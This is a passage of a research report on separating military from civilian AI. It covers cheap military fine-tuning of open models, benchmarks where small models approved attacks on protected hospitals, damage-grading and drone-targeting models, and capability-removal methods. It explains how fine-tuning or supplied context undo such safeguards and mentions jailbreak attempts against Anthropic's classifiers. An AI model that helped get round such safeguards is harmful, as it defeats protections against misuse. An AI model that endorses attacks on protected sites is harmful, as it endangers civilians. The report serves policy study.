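| Continued pretraining | 107 million tokens | 10 million tokens | 1 | 4 |
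| Fine-tuning, first round | 255,000 pairs | 939,000 examples | 2 | 80 |
| Fine-tuning, second round | 255,000 pairs | 100,000 examples | 1 | 22 |
| Training on better and worse answers | 19,000 pairs | 273,000 pairs | 1 | 60 |

The total is about 166 chip-hours, of which 162 went to the later stages. The work ran on two or three chips at a time and took about three days. At an assumed rental price of $10 per chip-hour, the computing would cost less than $2,000.

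The team's chips processed about 117 million tokens in four chip-hours. At the same speed, pretraining on 36 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 million chip-hours, so the entire conversion used roughly one seven-thousandth of the computing needed for pretraining. The true ratio could differ considerably, because the four hours is a rounded figure and Alibaba used different equipment and settings. But even if the conversion's true share is ten times this estimate, it used less than 1% of the original computing.

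Much of this small sum went towards general training rather than making the model military. Counting repeats, about three quarters of the examples in the later stages were general ones, which taught the model to hold a conversation and preserved its other abilities. A developer who starts with a finished chat model, as EdgeRunner AI did, might need fewer of these examples. The company's own runs also suggest that training could cost less. At medium effort, a version trained on the military records for one pass did about as well as the released version, which was trained for ten.

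The estimate leaves out several costs. The South Korean team used other language models to write and filter the training material, and it had to pay its staff. The first attempt may not be good enough, as EdgeRunner AI's 40 runs show. An army would also have to test the model and connect it to its own systems, which might cost much more than the training. The conversion is only this cheap because Alibaba had already paid for the pretraining and published the weights. Without access to a suitable model, an army would have to pay for pretraining itself.

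Putting a civilian model to military use is even cheaper without further training. Park and colleagues left Qwen3-8B unchanged and gave it a search tool that looked up relevant military passages before each answer. Its score on open questions rose from 55.2 to 60.4, more than half the gain that training produced in Salute-LLM. Its score on multiple-choice questions rose from 77.3% to 80.9%, about two fifths of the gain from training. Answers took about four seconds each instead of less than half a second. An inspector who examined the system's weights would find only the civilian model that anyone can download, because the military material is in a separate collection of documents.

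### Knowing doctrine and making decisions

The EdgeRunner and Salute tests mostly measure knowledge. One question in the Salute test is why the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, thinks the pursuit of a "blemish-free record" harms the military. Qwen3-8B named his predecessor, Lloyd Austin, suggested that Hegseth's name might be a mistake or belong to a little-known official, and made general remarks on leadership. Salute-LLM, whose training included ten years of military news, answered that fear of mistakes makes officers avoid necessary risks. The training had supplied a fact that Qwen3-8B lacked. That is useful, but it is little evidence of whether either model could plan an operation.

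In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested decisions instead. They wrote 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, removed the names of countries and places, and asked nine general models what a commander should do. Three large language models scored the plans from 0 to 1 on choice of targets, use of forces, timing and protection of the commander's own troops. They also checked whether each plan was legal, using checklists by experts in military law.

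The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.84 for decision quality and stayed within the law in 92% of the situations that tested legal compliance. The three small models, with roughly 3 to 4 billion weights each, scored between 0.17 and 0.22 and stayed within the law in 31% to 38.5% of those situations. They often approved attacks on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that these were protected. Three of the nine models also served as judges, which may have raised their own scores, but this could hardly explain such a wide gap.

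The small models did even worse after compression, which stores each weight in fewer bits so that a model fits on a modest computer. At four bits per weight, the legal score of Llama-3.2-3B fell from 31% to 7.5%. EdgeRunner 20B also uses a four-bit format for many of its weights, but this may harm it less because OpenAI released the original model in the same format.

WARBENCH does not refute EdgeRunner AI's claim, because it tested neither EdgeRunner 20B nor Salute-LLM. Both have more weights than the small models in the study, and both had military training. But the results show why good answers about doctrine are weak evidence of good decisions. Small models did well in *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which put 519 multiple-choice questions on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics to a range of models without military training. Those with 7 or 8 billion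 weights got between 81% and 91% right, not far below the top score of 95%. The format made this easier, since each question offered only three answers and a model could get a third right by guessing. WARBENCH gave no options, and a model had to recognise unprompted that a law applied.

These two studies mostly tested different models, so the comparison between them is loose. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) allows a cleaner comparison because it measured facts and judgement in the same models. It gave twenty general models packets of ten to twelve documents about an invented crisis and asked for the analysis that a military staff writes before it starts to plan. Graders checked the analyses against 1,257 points that experts had listed, and the best model got 62% of them right. Across the models in the main comparison, the analyses included 58% of the points that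 a single document stated outright, 49% of those that required combining several facts, and only 33% of those that a planner would have to infer.

In one scenario about a US operation to protect civilians in Cuba, Claude Opus 5 listed the regime's weaknesses and separately recommended publishing evidence of its killings. The commander's central idea was that protecting civilians would weaken the regime, but the model never explained how. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did not ask human planners to write their own analyses, so nobody knows how many of these points a real staff would have missed. Still, the pattern held for every model, including the largest.

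This limits how far the parity claim supports a proposal to restrict armies to smaller models. EdgeRunner 20B may be a reasonable substitute for GPT-5 when a medic needs to look up a procedure, but no published test shows that it could replace a large general model in planning, where Hickey expects breadth to matter most. Even if it could, the army would have replaced a large general model with a small general one, which wouldn't help a rival tell the army's models from civilian ones.

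### How the two models do on the three tests

Neither EdgeRunner 20B nor Salute-LLM separates military AI from civilian AI. Each gained military abilities from its training and kept almost all the general abilities of the civilian model it was made from. Civilian models can also do well on military tasks. GPT-5, a commercial product, had the highest military score in the Salute comparison. A developer who wanted to remove civilian abilities would have to do so deliberately, for instance by leaving material out of pretraining.

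The two models do little better on visibility. An outsider with a copy of either could ask it about doctrine, but good answers would not show that it was a military model, because GPT-5 also gives good answers. The training would be hard to detect, since the South Korean team needed at most three chips. Use would be hard to detect too, because a model that runs on a laptop without a network connection sends no traffic to a data centre. The best evidence would be the fine-tuning data, as Hickey expected. Park and colleagues plan to release theirs to approved researchers, but an army would have good reason to keep its own secret.

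A separation between civilian and military models would be easy to undo, because three days of training on a few rented chips can turn a civilian model into a military one. Converting EdgeRunner 20B back is unnecessary, because users can ask it for civilian work. Developers of capable models could make military conversion harder by keeping their weights private, but the weights of gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3 are already public.

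## Image-recognition and air-combat models: narrow models with and without civilian uses

The EdgeRunner and Salute models were specialised but not narrow, so image-recognition models are a better test of Hickey's idea that a narrow scope could mark a model as military. Models that grade damage to buildings or find vehicles in drone footage cannot write a letter or plan a journey, but both kinds have civilian as well as military users. The AI pilots that the US military has tested in mock air combat are about as narrow, but no civilian customer needs what they do.

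### How an object detector works

An object detector takes in a picture and returns a set of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. For a street scene, it might return a box labelled "car" with a score of 0.93 and another labelled "bicycle" with a score of 0.41. The user sets a threshold, such as 0.5, and the software discards every box that scores below it. The early layers of the network respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later layers combine these into wheels, windows and whole vehicles.

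Developers limit what a detector can find when they write its list of labels. If the list contains only cars, trucks and buses, the detector will either miss a tank or label it a truck. Some lists are fairly long. *Building Disaster Damage Assessment in Satellite Imagery with Multi-Temporal Fusion* (2020) describes xView, a public collection of satellite images in which more than a million objects each have one of 60 labels.

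The training pictures matter as much as the list. People draw the correct boxes on many pictures, and the model learns to match them. A detector trained only on roadside pictures of vehicles may fail to recognise them from the air. Ukraine's defence ministry ran into this problem in 2022, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report from the Washington research centre CSIS. A team called Avengers had trained models to follow Russian columns, using footage from fixed cameras along main roads. When the Russians left northern Ukraine, those models lost much of their value, and the team had to prepare labelled pictures from drones, which showed objects at other angles and sizes.

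A developer can usually keep most of an existing detector when adapting it to recognise new kinds of object. The edges and shapes that help it recognise a delivery van also help it recognise an armoured vehicle, so fine-tuning on new pictures is often enough.

### Grading damage after a disaster or an air strike

An analyst can compare satellite images from before and after an event to show rescuers which buildings collapsed in an earthquake, or to show an air force which buildings it destroyed in an air strike. Air forces call the military task bomb-damage or battle-damage assessment.

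Models can do this comparison too. They grade individual pixels instead of drawing boxes, but like detectors, they depend on labels and training pictures. Usually, one network finds the buildings in the earlier image and another compares the two images to grade the damage. Many of these networks use a design called U-Net, which researchers first developed for medical images.

The field's main training set, xBD, has a military origin and a civilian purpose. It contains 850,736 building outlines across 45,362 square kilometres and 19 natural disasters, including hurricanes, wildfires, floods and earthquakes (Gupta, Hosfelt and colleagues, 2019, *xBD*). Each building is outlined once before the disaster and once after, so the set covers about 425,000 buildings. Annotators graded each building on a four-step scale from "no damage" to "destroyed", with advice from NASA, the US disaster agency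 FEMA, California's fire service and the California Air National Guard. The Defense Department funded the work, and two of the paper's nine authors came from its Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces.

The same unit ran xView2, a 2019 competition to build the best damage-grading model from xBD. The U.S. Department of War, then called the Department of Defense, presented it as a way to spare emergency responders slow and dangerous surveys. Its announcement showed a building at a Florida air force base that Hurricane Michael had reduced to rubble. Knight (2022), in *Machine-Learning to Detect Battle Damage Using Satellite Images*, reports that the competition drew more than 2,000 entries and that responders used the top ones in the 2020 California wildfires. The users included FEMA and the United Nations Satellite Centre, but also the National Geospatial-Intelligence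 Agency, which supplies the US armed forces with satellite intelligence.

Knight was answering an inquiry to a Defense Department information centre about software for detecting battle damage. Much of the research in the answer concerned natural disasters, and Knight included it hoping that the methods would also work for battle damage.

Models trained to assess building damage from natural disasters can, to a large extent, also assess damage from war. *Building Damage Assessment in Conflict Zones* (Risso, Goffi et al., 2024) ran the published weights of the winning model from xView2, a contest on natural-disaster damage, unchanged on satellite images of Mariupol, a Ukrainian city that Russian forces had besieged. The model's four networks together distinguished damaged from undamaged buildings with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two groups) of 84%. Retraining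 on Mariupol raised this to only 85%.

Retraining helped more when the networks had to sort buildings into three grades. The average F1 score on that task, which falls with both false alarms and misses, rose from 44% to 58%, almost entirely because the score for moderate damage rose from 35% to 73%. Risso and colleagues explain that war damage looks different from storm or flood damage, while intact buildings look much the same anywhere.

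*Efficient Fine-Tuning For Building Damage Assessment with High-Resolution Optical Satellite Imagery* (Gapp, Henry and colleagues, 2026) measured how little war data a disaster model needs. The team, at the German Aerospace Center, trained a newer model on xBD and on computer-generated disaster scenes. The model scored about 0.76 for grading damage on held-out xBD images but far less on Ukrainian cities. The team then fine-tuned it on 48 labelled buildings, 12 for each of the four damage grades, and tested it on a different part of the same city.

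| City | All grades, before | All grades, after 48 buildings | "Destroyed", before | "Destroyed", after 48 buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakhmut | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Mariupol | 0.13 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Rubizhne | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Sievierodonetsk | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.48 |

Gapp and colleagues estimate that labelling 48 buildings takes half an hour, and the fine-tuning took about six minutes on one chip. The low starting scores also exaggerate the gap, because the averaging method lets one weak grade sharply lower the total, and in Mariupol the model scored only 0.04 on "major damage". An air force checking its strikes would probably care most about "destroyed". On that grade, the disaster model did about as well before fine-tuning as after it in two of the four cities, and did better before fine-tuning in a third.

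The remaining gap does not clearly separate civilian from military work. Gapp and colleagues note that damage models also do badly on natural disasters they were not trained on, because buildings, landscapes and cameras differ from place to place. *A simple, strong baseline for building damage detection on the xBD dataset* (2024) points out that xBD's test pictures do not reveal this weakness, because they come from disasters that also appear in the training set. A relief agency would probably also have to fine-tune a model trained on American hurricanes before using it for an earthquake in Nepal.

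Keeping disaster models out of military hands would not achieve much either. When Risso and colleagues trained one of the networks on Mariupol, it scored 59% on the three grades if it started from the xBD weights and 56% if it did not. An air force with enough labelled pictures of its own could do without the civilian model.

### What the weights would reveal

Suppose an air force and a relief agency each fine-tuned the xView2 winner. The air force might train it on bombed airfields and bridges rather than the houses the agency used, and might add a label for craters. It would run the model only on the places it had attacked, while the agency would run it on a whole city.

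An outsider with both sets of weights would struggle to tell which was which. The weights don't record which places the model is used to examine. An extra label such as "crater" would appear as an extra output, but the weights identify outputs only by number, and the label's name would normally be in a separate file that the owner could withhold. The effect of the training pictures is spread across many weights, so to find it the outsider would have to run both models on pictures of several kinds of damage and compare their scores.

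The method Gapp and colleagues used leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Someone who received the two sets separately could at least see that something had been added to a civilian model. But the owner can add the new weights to the old ones and hand over a single file of the usual size.

Even proof that a model had trained on war damage would not show that it belonged to an army, because relief agencies also work in wars and want models that recognise bomb damage to buildings. One of Risso's co-authors works for the Italian Red Cross, and the European Space Agency funded their study under a humanitarian programme. *Open Access Battle Damage Detection* (2024) presents a free tool that maps destruction in places such as Ukraine and Gaza and estimates how many people have lost their homes.

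### Target recognition in drones over Ukraine

Hickey cited drones as an example of military AI that already differs from an office assistant, and evidence from the war in Ukraine supports his point. CSIS reports that Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets. The Avengers team found that several small models, each for one kind of footage, were much more accurate than a single model for everything. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* explains that models trained for specific, predictable tasks are easier to put into drones.

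These models are very different from ChatGPT but closely related to civilian image-recognition models. According to CSIS, Ukrainian engineers have saved time and money by building on open-source vision software. The American company Skydio developed tracking software in 2014 for consumer drones that filmed athletes, and later adapted it to find military equipment. Bondar (2026) writes in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that Russia's V2U attack drone reportedly runs a version of YOLOv5. This is a public object detector whose standard weights recognise 80 everyday things, such as people, cars and dogs.

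Bondar also suggests that the Russian company ZALA uses the same software in its Lancet attack drones as in civilian drones that inspect energy sites and look for fires. The evidence for this is thin. A Lancet operator told an interviewer about an AI feature called "Ira", and ZALA's civilian software is called IRRA. Still, Bondar finds that Russian companies with both civilian and military customers have integrated AI more successfully than purely military ones, partly because they have more varied data to train on.

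Military and civilian image-recognition models also share some labels. ZIR, a Ukrainian targeting system, can pick out tanks, artillery and air-defence systems, but also infantry, trucks, minivans and civilian cars. A traffic survey could use the labels for trucks, minivans and cars. The label "tank" is stronger evidence of a military purpose, since few civilians apart from journalists and researchers need to count tanks from the air.

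Some guidance software has no list of labels. In the Russian Molniya drone, the operator picks a target, and the software then follows that patch of the image by its contrast and movement, even if the radio link fails. According to Bondar, it does not classify what it is following. This software is narrower than a detector and less distinctively military, because a camera drone that keeps a cyclist in frame does much the same thing. A list of labels would make the software's purpose easier to recognise.

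Training data is the most military part of these systems, and Ukraine guards it closely. The Avengers team has built a large set of consistently labelled battlefield images, and approved companies train on selected parts of it. Livingstone (2026) reported in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that Ukraine extended access to British companies in September 2026. Mukhina (2026) reported in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* that access is limited to 12 companies and that the data stays inside the protected system. An inspector who saw such data would have little doubt about its purpose. However, ZIR's developers trained their model on open-source data, so secret battlefield footage is useful but not essential.

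The onboard computers are ordinary commercial products, so a drone's computer does not identify it as a weapon the way a warhead does. Ukrainian specialists found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that civilian robots also use, in the V2U. The German-made Vector, a reconnaissance drone that Ukraine flies, carries the same type. Bondar counted 705 AI-related components recovered from Russian drones and other unmanned systems, more than half of them from companies headquartered in the United States.

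Use of AI drones is growing quickly. In 2024 Ukraine built nearly two million drones and began buying 10,000 with AI features. By August 2026 more than 200 Ukrainian companies were working on AI drones, according to ForUA's *ШІ почав контролювати безпілотники на полі бою*, and the defence ministry wanted machine vision on every drone at the front. Autonomous navigation is attractive because it raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%, according to CSIS.

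People still make most decisions to attack. In GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, an interviewee recalls that a model once classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. Nobody died, but the mistake convinced the Ukrainians to keep a person giving the final confirmation. There may have been exceptions. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays an unconfirmed report that Ukrainian drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight in a test around mid-2024. Bondar thinks Russia has probably used a fully autonomous drone in combat, because the V2U drones that Ukrainians recovered in October and November 2025 could not communicate with an operator.

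The amount of human control makes little difference to the model. The same detector, with identical weights, can send a target to a soldier as a suggestion or straight to the flight controls.

### AI pilots for air combat

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 fighter that the US Air Force has modified for experiments. AI programs first flew it in December 2022, under a project of the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. In September 2023 one of them flew it in a mock dogfight against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA announced the contest in April 2024 but did not say who won. It said the safety pilots aboard the X-62A had not needed to take over.

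These programs learned by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. For a dogfight, a developer can add points when the program gets behind its opponent and subtract them when it crashes. Most of this practice happens in a simulator. In a simulated contest that DARPA held in August 2020, a program by the company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot all five times, although it had perfect information about the opponent's position, which a real pilot would not have.

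An air-combat model of this kind takes in the positions and movements of two aircraft and outputs commands for the controls. It doesn't process text or images, so it can't summarise a report or inspect a pipeline. Airlines have no need to manoeuvre into a firing position behind another aircraft, though civilian aircraft do need to fly safely near one another. This reasoning rests on the model's inputs, outputs and training goal rather than on a published trial of the programs in civilian flying, but such a trial seems unlikely to reveal a use for them.

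The model also depends on its aircraft. Its commands suit how hard an F-16 can turn and how quickly it responds, and they would be useless or dangerous in an airliner. The X-62A can imitate the handling of other aircraft, so the model is tied to a type of handling rather than to one airframe. Moving it to a very different aircraft would still require a new simulator and more training.

The methods and software surrounding the dogfighting model are less exclusively military. Bill Gray, the chief test pilot at the Air Force's test pilot school, said the lessons from the dogfights apply to any task for an autonomous system. Shield AI, which bought Heron Systems in 2021, calls its AI pilot software Hivemind. According to CSIS, Hivemind helped a reconnaissance drone in Ukraine work out its position without GPS, an ability civilian aircraft could also use. The separation between military and civilian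 AI therefore applies to the trained dogfighting model, but not to everything its developers sell.

### A narrow task and a task only armed forces have

The dogfighting model and the damage-grading model are both narrow, but only the dogfighting model separates military from civilian AI, because only armed forces need to win dogfights. Rescuers as well as air forces need to find ruined buildings. A model that works only in a fighter aircraft also has no civilian machine to run on, which separates it further from civilian AI.

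| Model | Separation | Visibility | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage grader | None: both sides need the task | Poor: weights do not identify the owner | Very poor: minutes of fine-tuning |
| Drone target detector | Partial: some labels are purely military | Moderate: test pictures can expose military labels | Poor: civilian detectors are easy to adapt |
| Tracker that follows any chosen object | None | Poor: no labels to find | None: it needs no conversion |
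| Air-combat model | Strong | Good in a simulator, poor from weights alone | Fairly good: needs a simulator, an aircraft and flight tests |

Labels only partly separate military detectors from civilian ones, because they can reveal a military purpose but cannot rule one out. A detector whose only label is "tank" is plainly military. But the absence of that label from a civilian detector would not reassure a rival, because the detector's owner could add it with a short training run that nobody outside would notice.

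An air-combat model takes much longer to produce. More than two years passed between Heron's win in the simulator and the first AI flights in the X-62A. DARPA counted over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights. Later programmes will probably move faster, but they will still need a fighter and somewhere to fly it. An observer can tell that the fighter is military but not whether a person or a program is flying it.

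Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, consider the gap between civilian and military uses of AI unusually small. They would also base regulation on how a system is used, singling out systems in which AI is essential and contributes to decisions about lethal force. Under that definition, a damage grader would count if an air force used it to choose what to bomb again, but not if a relief agency used the same weights to send ambulances. This may be a sensible basis for regulation, but an inspector would have to examine how the owner uses the model, because the weights would be little help.

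The effect of Hickey's proposal would therefore depend heavily on which narrow models it allowed. If a treaty let armed forces use any narrow model, they could keep damage graders, trackers and detectors that closely resemble civilian ones. Limiting them to models for purely military tasks would separate military AI from civilian AI more clearly, but it would also ban much of the software that now guides drones in Ukraine. A country that wants machine vision on every drone at the front is unlikely to accept that limit.

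## Experiments in leaving abilities out of a model

Limiting armies to purely military models would deprive them of much of the software they now use. States could instead limit civilian models, so that a model on general sale can't do military work. A rival could then watch a country's AI industry grow without treating every new model as a military gain. The closest experiments concern dangerous biology, where developers want a model that can teach a medical student about viruses but can't help anyone turn a virus into a weapon.

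Developers can restrict what a model does at three points. Before training, they can filter out the documents that teach an ability. During or after training, they can confine the ability to one part of the network and delete that part. Once the model is in use, they can make it refuse certain requests or send those requests to a weaker model. Filtering and deletion aim to leave the model without the ability, while refusal and rerouting keep the ability in the weights and restrict who can use it.

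### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models trained on a little of the remaining text twice to reach that total.

To build the filter, the team had a language model read scientific papers on sensitive biology and list terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing. The strict filter deleted every document that contained at least two of these terms. That removed 8.42% of documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final part, which used more specialised text. This rule also deletes harmless documents, so in a milder version a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the final part, which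 reduced deletions to 4.96% of documents there. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training, even in the version that used the most.

The team measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a public test with four possible answers per question. It covers harmless facts that people with dangerous knowledge would also tend to know. A model could score 46% just by picking the longest answer, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer without seeing the question. It also ran a harder version in which the model judged each answer without seeing the others. Random guessing would score about 25% on either version.

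| Test | No filter | Strict filter | Milder filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive biology, answers side by side | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Sensitive biology, answers judged separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (57 academic and professional subjects) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of MMLU and three other general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing on the harder version, but well above guessing when they could compare answers. General ability hardly changed. The milder filter's higher average may be luck, since the table shows only one training run per model. None of these models was strong, because the team stopped training once the unfiltered one reached 50% on the original biology test.

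The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on biology papers. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps and 305 million tokens, whereas earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. Further training on unrelated Wikipedia text restored none of the knowledge in the filtered models, but it quickly undid Circuit Breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of a chosen subject.

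In absolute terms this resistance is modest. The 305 million tokens are about one part in 1,800 of the model's training data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the computing for one such attempt would cost less than $100. Their estimate assumes that someone already has suitable text, and O'Brien and colleagues consider obtaining that text the real obstacle. WMDP's documents and tests cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

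A user can also get round the filter without training the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and put a summary containing the answer in each prompt. The filtered models did well, because they could still read and reason about facts they had never learned. Adding Circuit Breaking to the filter made the models much worse at using the supplied facts, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied facts together.

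Filtering can also remove a much larger subject. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered individual tokens rather than whole documents, which did less harm to the models' knowledge of other subjects. In their largest models, filtering slowed the learning of medicine by a factor of 7,000, measured in compute, and the effect grew with model size. Even the largest models were small, with 1.8 billion weights. The filtered models would also be of little use to a hospital, because they learned so little medicine.

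Developers have also excluded training data from released models. Evo 2 learned from about 9 trillion base pairs, the paired chemical letters of DNA, by predicting the next letter in a genome much as a language model predicts the next word. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. According to *The time window before biological AI spreads*, this weakened the model's predictions about human viruses. Later studies found that further training could restore at least some of the missing ability.

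Maiwald and colleagues measured how the effects of such exclusions change with scale by training protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, on data with and without viral proteins. From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered models improved 99% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in non-viral proteins, but only 36% as much for viral proteins. Undoing the filter in the largest model cost at most about $80 in computing. This cost rose with model size, and the researchers think it could become a real obstacle for much larger models.

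### Cutting a general model down

Developers could also make a narrow model by training it on one subject alone, or by taking a general model and removing its abilities in other subjects. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) reports obstacles to both methods.

The first experiment used an artificial task. A network receives a row of 64 zeros and ones and must output whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even. Four simple versions of the task use four positions each, and a hard version uses all 16 of those positions. Of 40 networks trained on a mixture of the simple and hard versions, 27 learned the hard one. When networks were trained on the hard version alone, none of the 40 learned it within 2 billion examples.

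The simple versions seem to supply intermediate steps. If the four groups of positions contain 1, 2, 3 and 0 ones, a network that has learned the simple versions can label the groups odd, even, odd and even. Two are odd, so the total is even. A network that has never seen the simple versions has to find the right combination of 16 positions all at once.

Some military skills may build on broader ones in the same way. A model may need to understand language, geography and human motives well before it can learn to plan a campaign, and it may learn these poorly from military text alone. Michaud and colleagues warn that their task is fairly contrived. They also point out that self-driving cars don't need broad training on text, and neither did the AI pilots that flew mock dogfights.

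Cutting down a general model would be easy if each skill had its own neurons, the network's processing units. The researchers tested this on networks that had learned two unrelated hard tasks. They deleted as many neurons as they could while keeping one task recoverable, but they could often recover part of the other task too. How entangled the two tasks were depended heavily on the random starting point of training. Extra training that pushed unneeded groups of weights towards zero worked better, and the unwanted task did not come back afterwards.

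Michaud and colleagues also cut down Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, to specialise it in the programming language Python. After some further training to repair the damage, deleting random parts worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least relevant to Python. But cutting down the existing model took much less data than training a small Python model from scratch. The researchers didn't test what else the smaller models could do, so the models may have kept abilities unrelated to Python.

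If cutting down a general model is the cheapest way to make a narrow military one, an army that follows Hickey's proposal will probably have the general model too. A rival would have to trust that the army had deleted its copy.

### Confining knowledge to a removable part

Developers may do better to choose, during training, where a network stores what it learns about a subject. The training algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error. These figures, called gradients, determine how each weight changes. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed blocking some of these changes, depending on the training example. A text about virology, for instance, would change only the weights set aside for that subject. Deleting those weights afterwards should remove most of what the model learned about virology.

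In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used a refined version of the method to remove knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million weights, trained on Wikipedia. The method made training on general subjects about 5% to 6% less efficient. Bringing the model's knowledge of biology up to an ordinary model's level took 92 million tokens of biology text, the same as after strict filtering. It took only 13 million after RMU, a common method for suppressing knowledge in a model that has already been trained.

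This approach works better than filtering when some documents are mislabelled. Once part of the network has specialised in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject also changes mainly that part. Shilov and colleagues showed this by removing Spanish from a small model trained on English and Spanish stories. They left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled, but the rest of the network learned only as much from them as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of that amount. This would matter for military knowledge, because it is scattered through news, history and engineering, and nobody could label all of it.

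In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) built a model with four removable modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A developer can switch each module on or off, so one training run produces 16 combinations of abilities. The researchers measured removal by the share of its training an ordinary model would need to predict text on the removed subject equally well, so a lower percentage means more thorough removal. When half the training data had no labels, the share was 60% for their method and 85% for filtering.

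A model that does as well on a subject as one with 60% of its training has not forgotten that subject. The researchers suspect that in small models, much of this remaining score reflects a general command of language. They tested models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, and removal was stronger in the larger ones. However, their fine-tuning attack was weak, using only about half a million tokens of text on each removed subject.

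Both of these methods require a new pretraining run. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead moved knowledge within finished models. They used mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sections called experts. The team added new experts, trained them on hazardous text while training the old ones on general text, and then deleted the new ones. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a Chinese open-weight model, this lowered the WMDP-Bio score from 83.2% to 34.8% and changed the MMLU score by less than 3 points.

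After a light clean-up and 250 million tokens of ordinary further training, the score rose from 32.4% to 42.8%. With RMU, it rose from 44.1% to 78.3%. But the team put the removable experts back for this training and took them out again afterwards, so those experts may have absorbed some of what the model relearned. An army with only the public version would train it without them, and would choose text on the missing subject.

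*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes gradient routing experiments on larger models with up to 32 billion weights. These experiments target unwanted behaviour rather than knowledge.

Removable modules would let a developer sell a limited version of a model to the public and give the full version to an army. The public version would be worse at military work, but the army's version would still do everything a civilian model does, so the separation would only go one way.

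### Restricting who can use an ability

In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms, without deleting anything from it. Claude Fable 5 went to the public, and Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems or run important infrastructure. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to train a competing model on its answers. A weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers those requests instead, and the user receives a notice. Mythos 5 does not have the cybersecurity limits.

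The headline of Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is slightly misleading, since the weights behind Fable 5 still contain cyber capabilities. The classifiers seem to keep most people from using them. Anthropic offered rewards for a universal jailbreak, a trick that would defeat the safeguards on almost any request, and more than 1,000 hours of attempts produced none. The UK AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test.

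The limits also restrict legitimate work. Rerouting occurs in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but it affects most requests about biology and chemistry, so a cancer researcher may notice it far more often than an accountant. Anthropic planned to give some biologists access without those limits.

This arrangement depends on the company keeping the weights private. Because Anthropic did so, it could suspend access to both models and later restore it. Private weights also leave the company in control of the limits, and it can lift one for a chosen customer without retraining the model, as Anthropic does for users of Mythos 5.

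### Military tasks and the civilian skills behind them

Dangerous biology suits these methods because it is a fairly small body of facts. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents. They contrast this with toxic language, where filtering has given mixed results, perhaps because a model doesn't need precise facts to be offensive. But much of what an army wants from a model is general skill, such as planning or programming, which the model learns from many kinds of text.

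The table lists eight military tasks and the civilian skill each depends on. The last column gives the specifically military material that a developer might try to leave out.

| Military task | Civilian skill | A civilian user | Military material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying a brigade | Forecasting demand and planning routes | Supermarket chain | Fuel and ammunition tables |
| Planning an offensive | Long-term planning against a competitor | Company entering a new market | Military doctrine |
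| Analysing intelligence reports | Comparing and summarising documents | Law firm | Details of units and equipment |
| Finding vehicles in drone footage | Recognising objects in images | Traffic authority | Labelled pictures of tanks |
| Following intercepted radio calls | Transcription and translation | Hospital with foreign patients | Military slang and call signs |
| Updating a weapon's software | Programming | Any software company | Technical details of the weapon |
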